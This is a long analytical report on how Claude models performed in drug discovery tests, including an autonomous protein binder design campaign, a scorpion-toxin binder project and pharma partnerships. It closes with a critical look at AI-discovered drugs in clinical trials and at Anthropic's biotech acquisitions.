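A company that doesn't apply for approval may not lose much, judging by Anthropic's own tests. On designing new proteins that bind a target, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%. On a broader test of scientific computing, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its blocks on, and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. An unapproved company could therefore come close to Mythos on both tests by using Fable for general analysis and Opus for drug design. But Anthropic turned off Opus 5.5's safeguards for the protein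 test, so an ordinary customer might get worse results. Companies working on viruses, toxins and other subjects where Opus also refuses to help have the most to gain from approval.

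## What tests of Claude in drug research have found

The best-documented test of Claude in drug research is a protein design campaign that Anthropic published on August 18, 2026. Claude designed small proteins meant to attach to 15 targets, and two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured which ones attached. In October, Anthropic published results from a smaller campaign against scorpion venom, which it ran with an investment research firm, and from six partnerships with drug developers and investors. Anthropic took part in all of these tests, and none of them measured whether patients got better.

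### How the protein campaign worked

A binder is any molecule that attaches to a target. Claude designed minibinders, which are small proteins of 50 to 120 amino acids (an antibody has about 1,300). Researchers already design these with free, specialised AI models. One model generates a shape that fits against the target, another finds a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts how the protein and the target would fit together. A protein is more likely to bind if the third model predicts a close fit with high confidence.

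Someone still has to install these models, decide which part of the target to aim at, allocate computing time and choose which designs to make. Anthropic says this work takes a computational expert days, and often weeks. The campaign tested whether Claude could do it alone.

Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gives the full account in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. Like Kamber, who ran the chemistry test, Shanehsazzadeh works for Anthropic and lists Claude Science as a co-author. Claude started from a prompt of about 16,000 words, roughly a third of which was scientific guidance. The rest covered matters such as how to pace spending, supervise sub-agents and check results, and Anthropic had revised it over several trial runs until Claude could reliably keep working for a day or two. The prompt named the targets, but Claude decided where on each one a protein should attach and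 what that protein should look like.

Anthropic used two models: Opus 4.8, which any customer could use, and Mythos Preview, an early version of its restricted line. Each model had one 48-hour session to design against 14 targets at once, with up to $50,000 to spend on rented processors, enough for about 12,500 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Mythos Preview also had a separate 24-hour session for each of 16 targets, with up to $10,000 per session. Opus 4.8 had three such sessions.

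During the sessions, staff approved access requests and restarted Claude after crashes, but gave it no scientific advice. Claude returned 30 designs per target, ranked from most to least promising, and Anthropic ordered all of them unchanged. For one target, TNFα, Anthropic also ordered 30 designs that Claude had scored but not chosen.

Anthropic shuffled the orders so that neither laboratory could know which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it. Adaptyv Bio, in Lausanne, received 1,320 designs. It made the proteins, fixed them to a sensor and, in most cases, washed the target over them at five concentrations. If the target sticks, the light reflected from the sensor changes. Twist Bioscience, near San Francisco, tested 1,260 of the same designs in a slightly different way. Its work took less than three weeks, according to *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed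 protein binders*. One of the 16 targets clumped together and gave no usable results, so Anthropic reports on 15.

The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Adaptyv Bio's data alone showed 336 binders, and Anthropic counted 354 after combining both laboratories' data. Anthropic wrote the rule for combining the data after both laboratories had reported, which can let researchers favour the answer they want, but the rule only raised the hit rate (the share of designs that bound) from 25.5% to 26.8%.

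### How often the designs bound

Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. When the models worked on many targets at once, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Mythos Preview's bound to their targets. With one target per session, Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1%. Working on a single target may have helped, but Mythos Preview also had 2.8 times the computing budget per target, so the cause of the improvement can't be determined.

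Anthropic compares these rates with a usual 10% to 15%, which it calculated from Proteinbase, a public database of designed proteins. The comparison is loose because the people behind those entries worked on a different mix of targets with different budgets. In Claude's campaign, the target affected the hit rate much more than the model or the set-up did. On TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound. TREM2 and two other easy targets account for nearly half of the binders. On the remaining 12 targets, the hit rate was 17%.

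Adaptyv Bio's open design contests allow a fairer comparison because the laboratory has run them on six of the same targets and measured the entries with the same method. The table gives Shanehsazzadeh's count of comparable entries, with Claude's sessions combined.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Contest entries that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
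| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus glycoprotein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps on the top four targets, but it could easily explain the other two. Adaptyv Bio nevertheless writes that Claude surpassed the hit rates of all its contests, and that Claude's success rate on 15-PGDH was more than three times as high. The 15-PGDH comparison is based on one binder from Claude and one from the contest. Adaptyv Bio sells laboratory tests to people who design proteins with AI, so it stands to benefit if people believe AI does this well.

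Claude also had some advantages over the contestants. The contests were open to amateurs as well as experts, and few entrants are likely to have had $10,000 of computing per target. The reading material that Anthropic supplied included results from four of the six contests. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* points out that Claude had instructions not to start from existing binders. It seems to have followed them, since a later search of the Protein Data Bank found nothing similar for 98% of its designs. But it could have learned from the contest results which methods tend to work. The two contests missing from its reading were latent GDF-8, where it did clearly better than the entrants, and 15-PGDH, where it didn't. The latent GDF-8 test also ran without the usual control samples.

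### Three targets in detail

A hit rate counts weak and strong binders alike. Researchers measure affinity, or how tightly a binder holds its target, as the concentration at which half the binding sites are occupied, so a lower number means tighter binding. Anthropic counts anything below 10 nanomolar as high affinity, and 90 of the 354 binders qualified. Twelve of those 90 are for targets made of several joined copies, which can bind two designs at once and make each one appear to bind more tightly than it does.

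Claude's clearest win on affinity was for RBX1, part of the machinery that cells use to destroy unwanted proteins. Adaptyv Bio remade the winning contest entry and measured it alongside Claude's designs. Mythos Preview's top-ranked design bound at 3.9 nanomolar and the contest winner at 45, a more than elevenfold difference. The true gap may be smaller, because the winner bound at 26 nanomolar in the contest itself and Shanehsazzadeh's best overall estimate for Claude's design, which includes data from Twist, is 7.0. Those figures would make the gap a little under fourfold. Opus 4.8's top-ranked design, at 30 nanomolar, was about level with the contest winner.

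TNFα is a protein that triggers inflammation, and the arthritis drug Humira works by blocking it. Three copies of the protein join together, and a designer has to target the grooves between them. Several teams had reported no binders. Twelve of Claude's 150 designs bound to TNFα, and three of those also bound to the mouse version, which would make animal tests easier. Eight of the twelve were variations on a single shape, so Claude found only four distinct solutions.

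All twelve came from Opus 4.8. None of Mythos Preview's 60 designs bound, although it is generally the stronger model, and Anthropic says it isn't sure why. Each session ran only once, so this may be luck. The small difference between the two models' overall hit rates may be luck too.

None of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was a confirmed binder. This protein comes from the bacterium *E. coli* and has a smooth surface that attracts water and gives a binder little to hold on to. One design gave a weak but repeatable signal at Twist that fell short of the quality criteria. The test itself was sound, because a known binder attached as expected at Adaptyv Bio.

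This failure was hard to predict before laboratory testing. The prediction models' confidence scores were nearly as high for these designs as for the VEGF-A designs, of which 54 of 90 bound. A drug company using the method would have discovered the failure only after paying for the tests.

### How much of this was Claude's doing

Of the designs that Claude ranked first, 49% bound to their targets. A laboratory with little money could therefore test five designs per target instead of 30 and still have a good chance of finding a binder. But most of the ranking's success came from the specialist models, whose own confidence scores picked out binders about as well as Claude's ranking did.

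Claude's contribution was the labour of running those models, for up to two days without a break and on as many as 14 targets at once. Anthropic didn't give human experts the same tools and budget, so the test doesn't show how Claude's work compares with a person's. A comparison with a fixed script that ran the same models would also have been useful. In its announcement, Anthropic says Claude can design binders as well as or better than leading human experts. Shanehsazzadeh is more careful and explicitly doesn't claim that Claude beat what an expert could do with the same resources.

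Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) that few protein designers could afford to repeat the campaign. To lower the cost, the company had an internal research model work on the code of more than 30 of the specialist models. In just under four weeks, the research model made them run about four times as fast on average. Anthropic is giving away the faster code and sponsoring a design competition with Adaptyv Bio that includes laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. The faster code could easily be more useful to drug researchers than the 354 binders, since they can use it on any target.

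### Why a tight binder is only a first step

A design can bind to its target without changing what the target does, and neither laboratory tested for such a change. Humira, for example, helps patients because it stops TNFα from reaching its receptor. A protein that bound to some other part of TNFα would count as a binder in Anthropic's campaign but might not help patients. Claude aimed most of its designs at the surfaces that a target's natural partners use, which makes them more likely to block an interaction. Nobody has determined the structure of any design attached to its target, so all pictures of the two together are predictions.

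Adaptyv Bio says these proteins aren't therapeutics. It says researchers would first have to turn a binder into a form that drugmakers use, show that it stays stable and can be manufactured reliably, and check that it has the intended effect in living cells. They would then have to test it in more realistic models of human tissue, and finally show that it is safe and effective in a living body. Adaptyv Bio expects each step to be harder than the one before.

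Minibinders face extra problems because, as Anthropic acknowledges, they aren't a standard type of drug. The kidneys tend to filter such small proteins out of the blood quickly, and the immune system may attack an unfamiliar protein. Drugmakers have ways to address both problems, such as attaching the binder to part of an antibody, but each change requires more testing.

Researchers can't learn much from testing a drug in mice if it binds only the human version of its target. Of Claude's binders that Twist could check, 154 of 179 also attached to the monkey version of their target, and 130 of 233 attached to the mouse version. The results varied widely by target. Nearly all the TREM2 binders attached to the mouse protein, but only 2 of 36 did for PD-L1, a protein that many cancer drugs block.

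Marc Tessier-Lavigne, whose own company designs drugs with AI, described the same gap for antibodies in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*. Companies can now generate tight-binding antibodies for a large share of the targets they try, but they must next make those antibodies stable and easy to manufacture enough to be drug candidates. Tessier-Lavigne thinks progress has been fast but doesn't expect anyone to generate a finished candidate automatically soon.

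### An investment firm designs proteins against scorpion venom

In the summer of 2026, Citrini Research, which sells investment analysis, wanted to know whether AI drug discovery was worth investing in. It expected experts to contradict each other, so it decided to try designing a molecule itself. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026) reports that three of the five people involved had no background in science and the other two had a little. They set aside $200,000.

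Claude Science blocked their first prompt. Anthropic then sent them a questionnaire with more than 60 questions about security measures, and they had none of those measures in place. They instead did the work at Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's machines, with an internal model more advanced than any the company had released.

Citrini's team chose scorpion stings, which affect about 1.2 million people a year and kill thousands, according to 赵 in *3个月，5个“门外汉”，20万美元预算，Claude加持！“网红研究所”Citrini设计出了“抗蝎毒蛋白”*. Manufacturers still make the antivenom by injecting horses with venom and purifying the antibodies from their blood, which is slow and expensive. Citrini wanted small proteins that would bind the nerve toxins instead. It picked five toxins, from scorpions in regions including Mexico, Brazil and North Africa, and then added a harder goal, a single protein that would bind all five, which Claude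 warned was unlikely to work.

Citrini and Anthropic wrote a prompt of about 35 pages. EconoTimes' *Citrini Says Lab Costs Nearly Triple Computing in Claude Protein Test* (2026) reports that Claude generated 318,484 designs in 64 hours and selected 180, to which the researchers added 31. Under supervision, Claude also emailed scientists at Twist to ask whether they could make certain kinds of protein, and changed its plans based on their answers. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) reports that Adaptyv Bio and Twist then tested all 211 designs.

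Seventeen designs bound a toxin, a hit rate of 8%. Together they covered only four of the five toxins, so no design can have met the goal of binding all five. No one has shown that any of these proteins neutralises venom, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026). Other researchers' computer-designed proteins have protected mice from a lethal dose of snake venom toxin. Citrini's proteins would have to pass a similar test before they could be called a possible antivenom.

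The hit rate is well below the August campaign's 27%, even though Claude was a newer model and had more than 10,000 processor hours. This is probably partly because some designs had to fit several toxins at once.

赵 reports that Citrini spent $49,997 on computing and nearly $150,000 on laboratory work. That is about $12,000 per binder. Computing was only a quarter of the total, so better predictions could save much more than free computing would, by reducing the number of designs that need testing.

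With a lot of help, amateurs can now take the first step towards a drug. In this case, Anthropic's life scientists worked on the prompt, and an ordinary customer couldn't have used the model at all. Citrini concluded that AI in biology will progress both "alarmingly fast and not fast enough".

### Better molecules at three partners

龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* lists the results of the six partnerships, which Anthropic reported on October 27. Only Enveda reported results for the same task with and without Claude. Generate Biomedicines, Divergence Labs and BigHat Biosciences compared new molecules or genetic designs with older ones. Those comparisons can show that the new ones are better, but not that Claude was the reason. The Column Group and Bristol Myers Squibb have mostly described what they use Claude for.

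Generate Biomedicines is trying to make CAR-T cell therapy work on solid tumours as well as blood cancers. The therapy gives a patient's immune cells genetic instructions for making a receptor that recognises the cancer. Six scientists used Claude Code to propose new versions of a key part of those instructions. One version was about 70% shorter than the standard one, which should help because the viruses that usually carry such instructions into cells have limited room.

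In laboratory tests, cells with the shorter version made about ten times as many receptors, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer. The summary of Udinmwen's *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026) describes this as a tenfold boost in cell activity, but the tenfold figure is for receptors. More receptors don't automatically make a better therapy, because too many can exhaust the cells. The more efficient killing and longer activity are therefore more promising, but these results still come from cells in a dish. Solid tumours resist CAR-T partly by keeping immune cells out and shutting down those that get in, and a dish doesn't reproduce much of that.

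Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergies. In an allergic person, antibodies called IgE sit on immune cells and set off a reaction when they bind an allergen such as peanut protein. Neutralising the free IgE in the blood leaves those antibodies in place, so Divergence wants a drug that also strips them off the cells. Claude developed a detailed plan for such a drug and, working almost alone for about a month, produced some 35,000 antibody designs.

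The screening results are better evidence of quality than the number 35,000, which measures only how much Claude can produce. The planned drug has two working arms, and early tests found candidates for both: 3 that bind IgE and 20 that pull it off immune cells. Three of the 20 did this better than the existing standard drug. This is a stronger result than binding alone because the test measured the drug's intended effect. Divergence still has to combine the two arms in one molecule and keep both working.

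BigHat Biosciences had AI and an automated laboratory for improving antibodies and similar drugs before it worked with Anthropic. Over about ten weeks, the team tested roughly 1,010 variants of its molecules. Partway through, Claude and the researchers re-examined the raw data and changed what they measured and how they ran the experiments. The best variant bound more than ten times as tightly as before. A candidate aimed at cancer cells withstood temperatures 18°C higher, and another clumped more than a hundred times more slowly.

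BigHat's work is closer to real drug development than the minibinder campaign was. But the improvements in heat resistance and clumping came from different candidates, and the best result for each property doesn't show whether fixing one fault made another worse. BigHat would probably have made some progress in those ten weeks without Claude, though nobody knows how much.

### Faster paperwork and untested predictions

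Enveda's result is the easiest to interpret. Its manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents, so the company built a system that passes manufacturing records to Claude and flags possible problems. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems human reviewers had found, plus 7 they had missed. Human review time fell 89%, from more than 25 hours to less than 3.

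This test measures speed and quality together, and it compares Claude with people on the same pages. But 11 problems is a small sample, and a system that catches 85% of problems would find all 11 about one time in six. A missed error in drug manufacturing can spoil a batch or delay an approval, so a company would want to see the result repeated on many more documents before relying on a three-hour review. A test like this also doesn't show which problems both Claude and the reviewers missed.

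Claude also drafted two important regulatory documents for Enveda. One took four hours, while people typically take about three months for similar work. The three-month figure wasn't measured on the same document and probably includes time spent waiting for colleagues. A fair comparison would also count the hours experts need to check and correct Claude's draft.

The Column Group, an investment firm, is setting up a drug company called Pleiades, where a small team would use AI to run more projects, and riskier ones, than it otherwise could. Its first product is a Claude skill that judges whether a target is worth pursuing for a given disease. Pleiades has run the skill on 45 pairs of targets and diseases, but that count doesn't measure whether the judgements were right. A skill that did this well could be very valuable, but it is very hard to test. Pleiades could try it on old targets whose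 outcomes are known, but Claude's training data probably includes those outcomes.

Bristol Myers Squibb, the newest and by far the largest of the six partners, uses Claude to analyse trial plans for drugs in early human testing and to estimate how likely the trials are to succeed. Michael Pourdehnad, who leads early clinical development for blood cancers and cell therapy there, said that a single prompt produced a full first analysis that would normally take people days. No one can judge the accuracy of Claude's forecasts until the trials report, which usually takes years. The two companies plan to expand the work in 2027 to find out whether AI can raise the success rate of early development.

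## How much time and failure AI could remove from drug development

Vas Narasimhan, the Anthropic board member from Novartis, thinks AI tools could cut drug development time from about 12 years to seven or eight. Narasimhan also thinks they could double the share of drug candidates that succeed, from around 8% to 16%, according to MedCity News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO*. Cutting development time that much would require almost everything apart from experiments and trials to become nearly instant. Doubling the success rate probably depends on choosing better targets, which Narasimhan says AI still largely can't do.

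### Where the twelve years go

Narasimhan divides the delay into three parts. Information delay is the time scientists spend finding out what is already known. Operational delay is the time spent organising experiments and trials and moving the work through a large company. Biological delay is the time an experiment itself takes in cells, animals or people. Narasimhan expects AI to cut information delay almost to zero and reduce operational delay significantly, but says "the biological latency we're stuck with". Biological delay makes up about 60% of the total.

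Sixty percent of 12 years is 7.2 years, which leaves 4.8 years for everything else. To finish in eight years, a company would have to remove 4 of those 4.8 years. To finish in seven, it would have to remove all of them and speed up the biology by 0.2 years. Halving the other delays with AI would already be a huge change for a large drugmaker, but development would still take 9.6 years. Narasimhan's estimate is therefore close to the best case if the 60% figure is right.

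Anthropic wants to make research and development in the life sciences ten times as fast, SynBioBeta reported in May 2026. That would cut a drug's development from 12 years to about 14 months. But if biological delay stays at 7.2 years, even infinitely fast AI would make development only 1.7 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require doing without most of the experiments and trials.

The 60% figure is rough, though, and much of the time a trial takes isn't biological. Insilico Medicine, a biotech company listed in Hong Kong, is testing a lung drug called rentosertib in a phase 3 trial that treats each patient for one year. The first patient started in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Finding and enrolling patients probably accounts for most of the other two years.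 Generate Biomedicines began dosing patients in its phase 3 asthma trials in January 2026 and doesn't expect to finish enrolling them until the first half of 2028. If AI could find patients twice as fast, it might save about a year in trials like these.

Drug development across the industry hasn't become faster yet. The health data company IQVIA (2026) found that development times had lengthened and now match the longest of the past decade. Most of the drugs in its data entered development before today's AI models existed, so a large effect would be surprising this soon.

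### Why the right target may be worth more than speed

At an 8% success rate, a company must put an average of 12.5 drug candidates into human trials for each one that regulators approve. At 16%, it needs 6.25, so the same number of candidates produces twice as many approved drugs. Speeding up development without raising the success rate gives patients the same drugs sooner, which matters a lot to people who are ill now and reduces the cost of waiting for a return.

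Phase 2 has the most room for improvement because only 29% of drugs get through it. If that figure doubled and nothing else changed, overall success would double to 16%. At the trial costs given earlier, the cost per approved drug would fall by only about 30%, from about $1.2 billion to $840 million, because more drugs would go on to expensive phase 3 trials.

AstraZeneca has shown that a large drugmaker can improve this much. It reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and found recurring problems with the evidence for targets, the amount of drug reaching them and the choice of patients, according to Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*. It then demanded better evidence on each. The share of its candidates that made it through phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, before the current AI models existed. The starting rate was unusually low and the company changed several things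 at once, so better targets can't explain all of the improvement.

AI may struggle to repeat this if it learns from bad experiments. Jack Scannell, who coined the term "Eroom's law" for the long decline in the number of new drugs per dollar of research, says in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that feeding AI data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster. Suppose researchers test Alzheimer's drugs in mice whose disease only loosely resembles the human one. Testing ten times as many drugs would mostly give them more drugs that work in mice. Scannell thinks a slightly more realistic disease model would help more.

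Marc Tessier-Lavigne puts more of the blame on patient selection. He argued at the SynBioBeta conference that two thirds of clinical failures happen because companies can't identify the patients who would respond, even though the target and the drug are fine. That figure is probably too high. The reviews that Deep Phenotype collected attribute 51% to 66% of failures to a lack of efficacy for any reason, so for him to be right, nearly all of those drugs would have to be good ones given to the wrong patients. But if he is even partly right, AI could rescue some drugs without finding any new targets. His company, Xaira, is working towards this by switching off single genes in cells, measuring what changes, and training models to predict the effects.

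### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

As of November 18, 2026, the AIAIAI.FYI tracker listed no AI-discovered drug with FDA approval. The number in trials depends on what counts as AI-discovered. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, by Haque and Sai-Palm, covers drugs from companies that use AI in any part of the work. It lists 117 drugs from 63 companies as of December 2025, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. These counts aren't success rates, since many of the drugs are still in trials.

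*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) gave the first estimate of success rates for AI-discovered molecules, 80% to 90% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2. The phase 1 figure comes from 21 successes among 24 molecules, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer research. The usual phase 1 rate is 40% to 65%, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

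The phase 2 result is much less certain. Jayatunga and colleagues considered the 40% success rate similar to the historical average. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, an investment data firm, compared the same rate with a current industry average of 29% and saw an improvement. But only ten trials had finished, and ten trials of ordinary drugs with a 29% chance of success would do at least that well about one time in three.

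AI may be better at designing molecules than at understanding disease. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while phase 2 mostly tests the choice of target, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises a less favourable explanation from Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI companies work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The data are also weak. Many results come from the companies' own announcements, and the companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*.

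IQVIA reports a newer phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drugs at small companies over the latest three years. If every drug did that well in phase 1 and success rates in later stages stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 8% to 11%. Trial costs per approved drug would fall by only about 8%, because most of the extra drugs that passed phase 1 would fail in phase 2.

### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

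Rentosertib is the best-documented case of AI choosing both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, by blocking a protein called TNIK. Insilico's scientists report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from finding the target to naming a drug candidate in about 18 months. The typical figures given earlier total 4.5 years for the same work, so AI may have saved about three years.

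In a phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. But each group had only about 18 patients. IntuitionLabs gives the 95% ranges as 10.9 to 185.9 for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo, so chance could just about explain the difference.

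The trial mainly tested safety, and those results were mixed. Sixteen patients stopped treatment early, seven of them because of liver problems. Four of those seven were also taking nintedanib, which is approved for the disease and can itself harm the liver.

The phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with placebo in about 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls it the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, although Generate Biomedicines had started phase 3 testing of its AI-optimised asthma antibody months earlier. Insilico named rentosertib as its candidate in early 2021. If the results arrive on schedule in October 2029, going from target to phase 3 results will have taken about ten years, more than eight of them after AI had finished designing the molecule.

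The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In June 2026, it also beat Sotyktu, an approved pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison (Chu, *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. The FDA should decide whether to approve it by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

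Approval of zasocitinib would be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but not that AI can choose targets. Zasocitinib blocks the protein TYK2, and Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown with its own pill that blocking TYK2 works. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research objects to calling zasocitinib the first approved AI drug.

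### Other trials and failures

The other well-known drugs have had mixed results. The table uses details from IntuitionLabs and AIAIAI.FYI.

| Drug and company | Disease | Trial | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB-0895, Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials, 786 patients planned in each | Due in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| REC-4881, Recursion | Inherited bowel polyps | Phase 2, 12 patients measured, no placebo group | Median 43% reduction in polyps after 13 weeks |
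| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2 | Lesions shrank in 50% of high-dose patients and 28% on placebo; dropped in May 2025 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase 2a, 91 adults, 28 days | Met its safety goal but missed its goals for itch and inflammation |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Phase 1b | A blood marker of nerve damage rose instead of falling |
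| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase 1 | Missed the trial's criteria; dropped in 2022 |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Phase 1 | Stopped in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths |

The failures at BenevolentAI and Verge matter most for Narasimhan's second prediction because AI helped choose the targets of the drugs that failed. BenevolentAI's ointment was safe but didn't relieve the disease. The deaths in Schrödinger's trial show that companies using advanced computation can still miss serious toxicity. Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis, considers target choice and human toxicity the two main problems that AI hasn't solved, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

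Companies also drop drugs for lack of money. Recursion cut REC-994 and two other drugs after merging with Exscientia, and told Fortune that the decision was "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger (*The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, 2025). Schoenhaus, an expert, told Fortune that high interest rates had made funding scarce and that this, more than the technology, might explain the slow progress. Funding could explain why companies stopped some drugs early, but not why BenevolentAI's and Verge's drugs missed their goals.

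All of these drugs come from much older AI than Anthropic sells today. DSP-1181 entered trials in January 2020, and Nimbus identified zasocitinib that same year. Their record is a poor guide to what current models can do, and most phase 3 results for drugs designed with 2026 models probably won't arrive until the 2030s. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said it was "too early to call" in Tech Brew's *Anthropic's new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process*. Kauderer-Abrams added that even very successful drug design would leave about 90 other steps before a drug reached the market.

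### Whether biological delay can shrink

Better predictions could shorten the biological delay by replacing some experiments. Researchers are already developing methods to replace or complement animal tests, according to *AACR 2026*, de Miguel's (2026) report from a cancer conference. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs. Novartis' *Smarter decisions at scale* claims that AI trained on decades of data can help flag safety problems early, but gives no results. Replacing every animal test with AI would save only about a year, because all the preclinical tests usually take about that long. The larger gain would come from stopping bad drugs before they reached patients.

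Trials could also be smaller if drugs worked better. By the standard formula, about 15 patients per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as zasocitinib's. Phase 3 trials are much bigger partly because they also have to reveal side effects. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. AI could help researchers choose doses and patients, but a small trial would still probably miss rare harms.

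Trials can also save time by measuring an early sign of benefit, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting to see whether patients get better. AI might find more reliable signs, which would shorten trials for diseases that progress slowly. But early signs can mislead, as Merck found when its Alzheimer's drug lowered amyloid without helping patients. Researchers can only confirm that a new sign is reliable by following patients long enough to see whether they get better, so the first trials that use it may not be shorter.

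Regulators have so far changed little that would shorten trials of AI-designed drugs. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, efficacy or quality, according to IntuitionLabs. The guidance doesn't cover AI used only in early discovery. In January 2026 the agency published principles for good AI practice. Neither document lets a company skip a trial phase because AI designed its drug.

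The FDA does speed up work on individual drugs. It gave zasocitinib a priority review, which usually saves about four months, and in July 2026 it granted Fast Track status to an Insilico drug for mesothelioma, a type of cancer. Drugs discovered without AI are eligible for both. Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew that development can be shorter for certain rare diseases because the balance of risks and benefits is different. When patients have no good treatment, regulators may accept smaller trials and more uncertainty.

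## Anthropic's own drug programmes

Anthropic's first two drug programmes are for rare diseases of this kind, both inherited muscular dystrophies that begin in childhood. Anthropic acquired them in July 2026 by buying Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee. It had already been bringing in drug discovery experts for several months, beginning with a far more expensive purchase in April.

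### Coefficient Bio and the scientists

On April 3, 2026, the journalist Eric Newcomer published a letter from the venture capital firm Dimension telling its investors that Anthropic was buying Coefficient Bio, a New York startup. Anthropic was paying more than $400 million, all in shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026). Neither company would comment at the time, but Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* notes that TechCrunch confirmed the purchase with people close to the deal.

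Coefficient was about eight months old and had fewer than ten employees, so Anthropic paid over $40 million per employee. Dimension owned about half the company and reported a return of 38,513%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares*. If both figures are right, Dimension had invested about half a million dollars. Coefficient had built software for planning drug research and finding new drug opportunities, but in The Decoder's view Anthropic mostly wanted the team, which joined Eric Kauderer-Abrams's life sciences group.

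Chief executive Aris Theologis came from the business side of biotech. Two other founders, Samuel Stanton and Nathan Frey, had worked at Prescient Design, the drugmaker Genentech's machine learning group, according to Best AI Tools' *Anthropic acquires stealth biotech startup Coefficient Bio in 400 million stock deal*. There they helped develop a method called lab in the loop, in which AI models propose changes to an antibody, a laboratory makes and measures the new versions, and the results go back into the models before the next round. Genentech's team ran four rounds on antibodies against four targets, tested more than 1,800 variants and found some that bound 3 to 100 times as tightly as the originals.

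Anthropic wants the same kind of feedback for Claude. SynBioBeta reported that the company is hiring biologists and building wet labs (laboratories for physical experiments). Anthropic can already buy experiments, as it did for the protein campaign in August, but its own laboratory would let its scientists repeat an odd result the next morning and record everything that failed. Published papers mostly leave out failures, so a model that learned biology from them was trained on far more successes than failures.

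Anthropic's best-known scientific hire is John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold helps researchers design molecules, so Jumper's record is less relevant to the harder problem of choosing drug targets.

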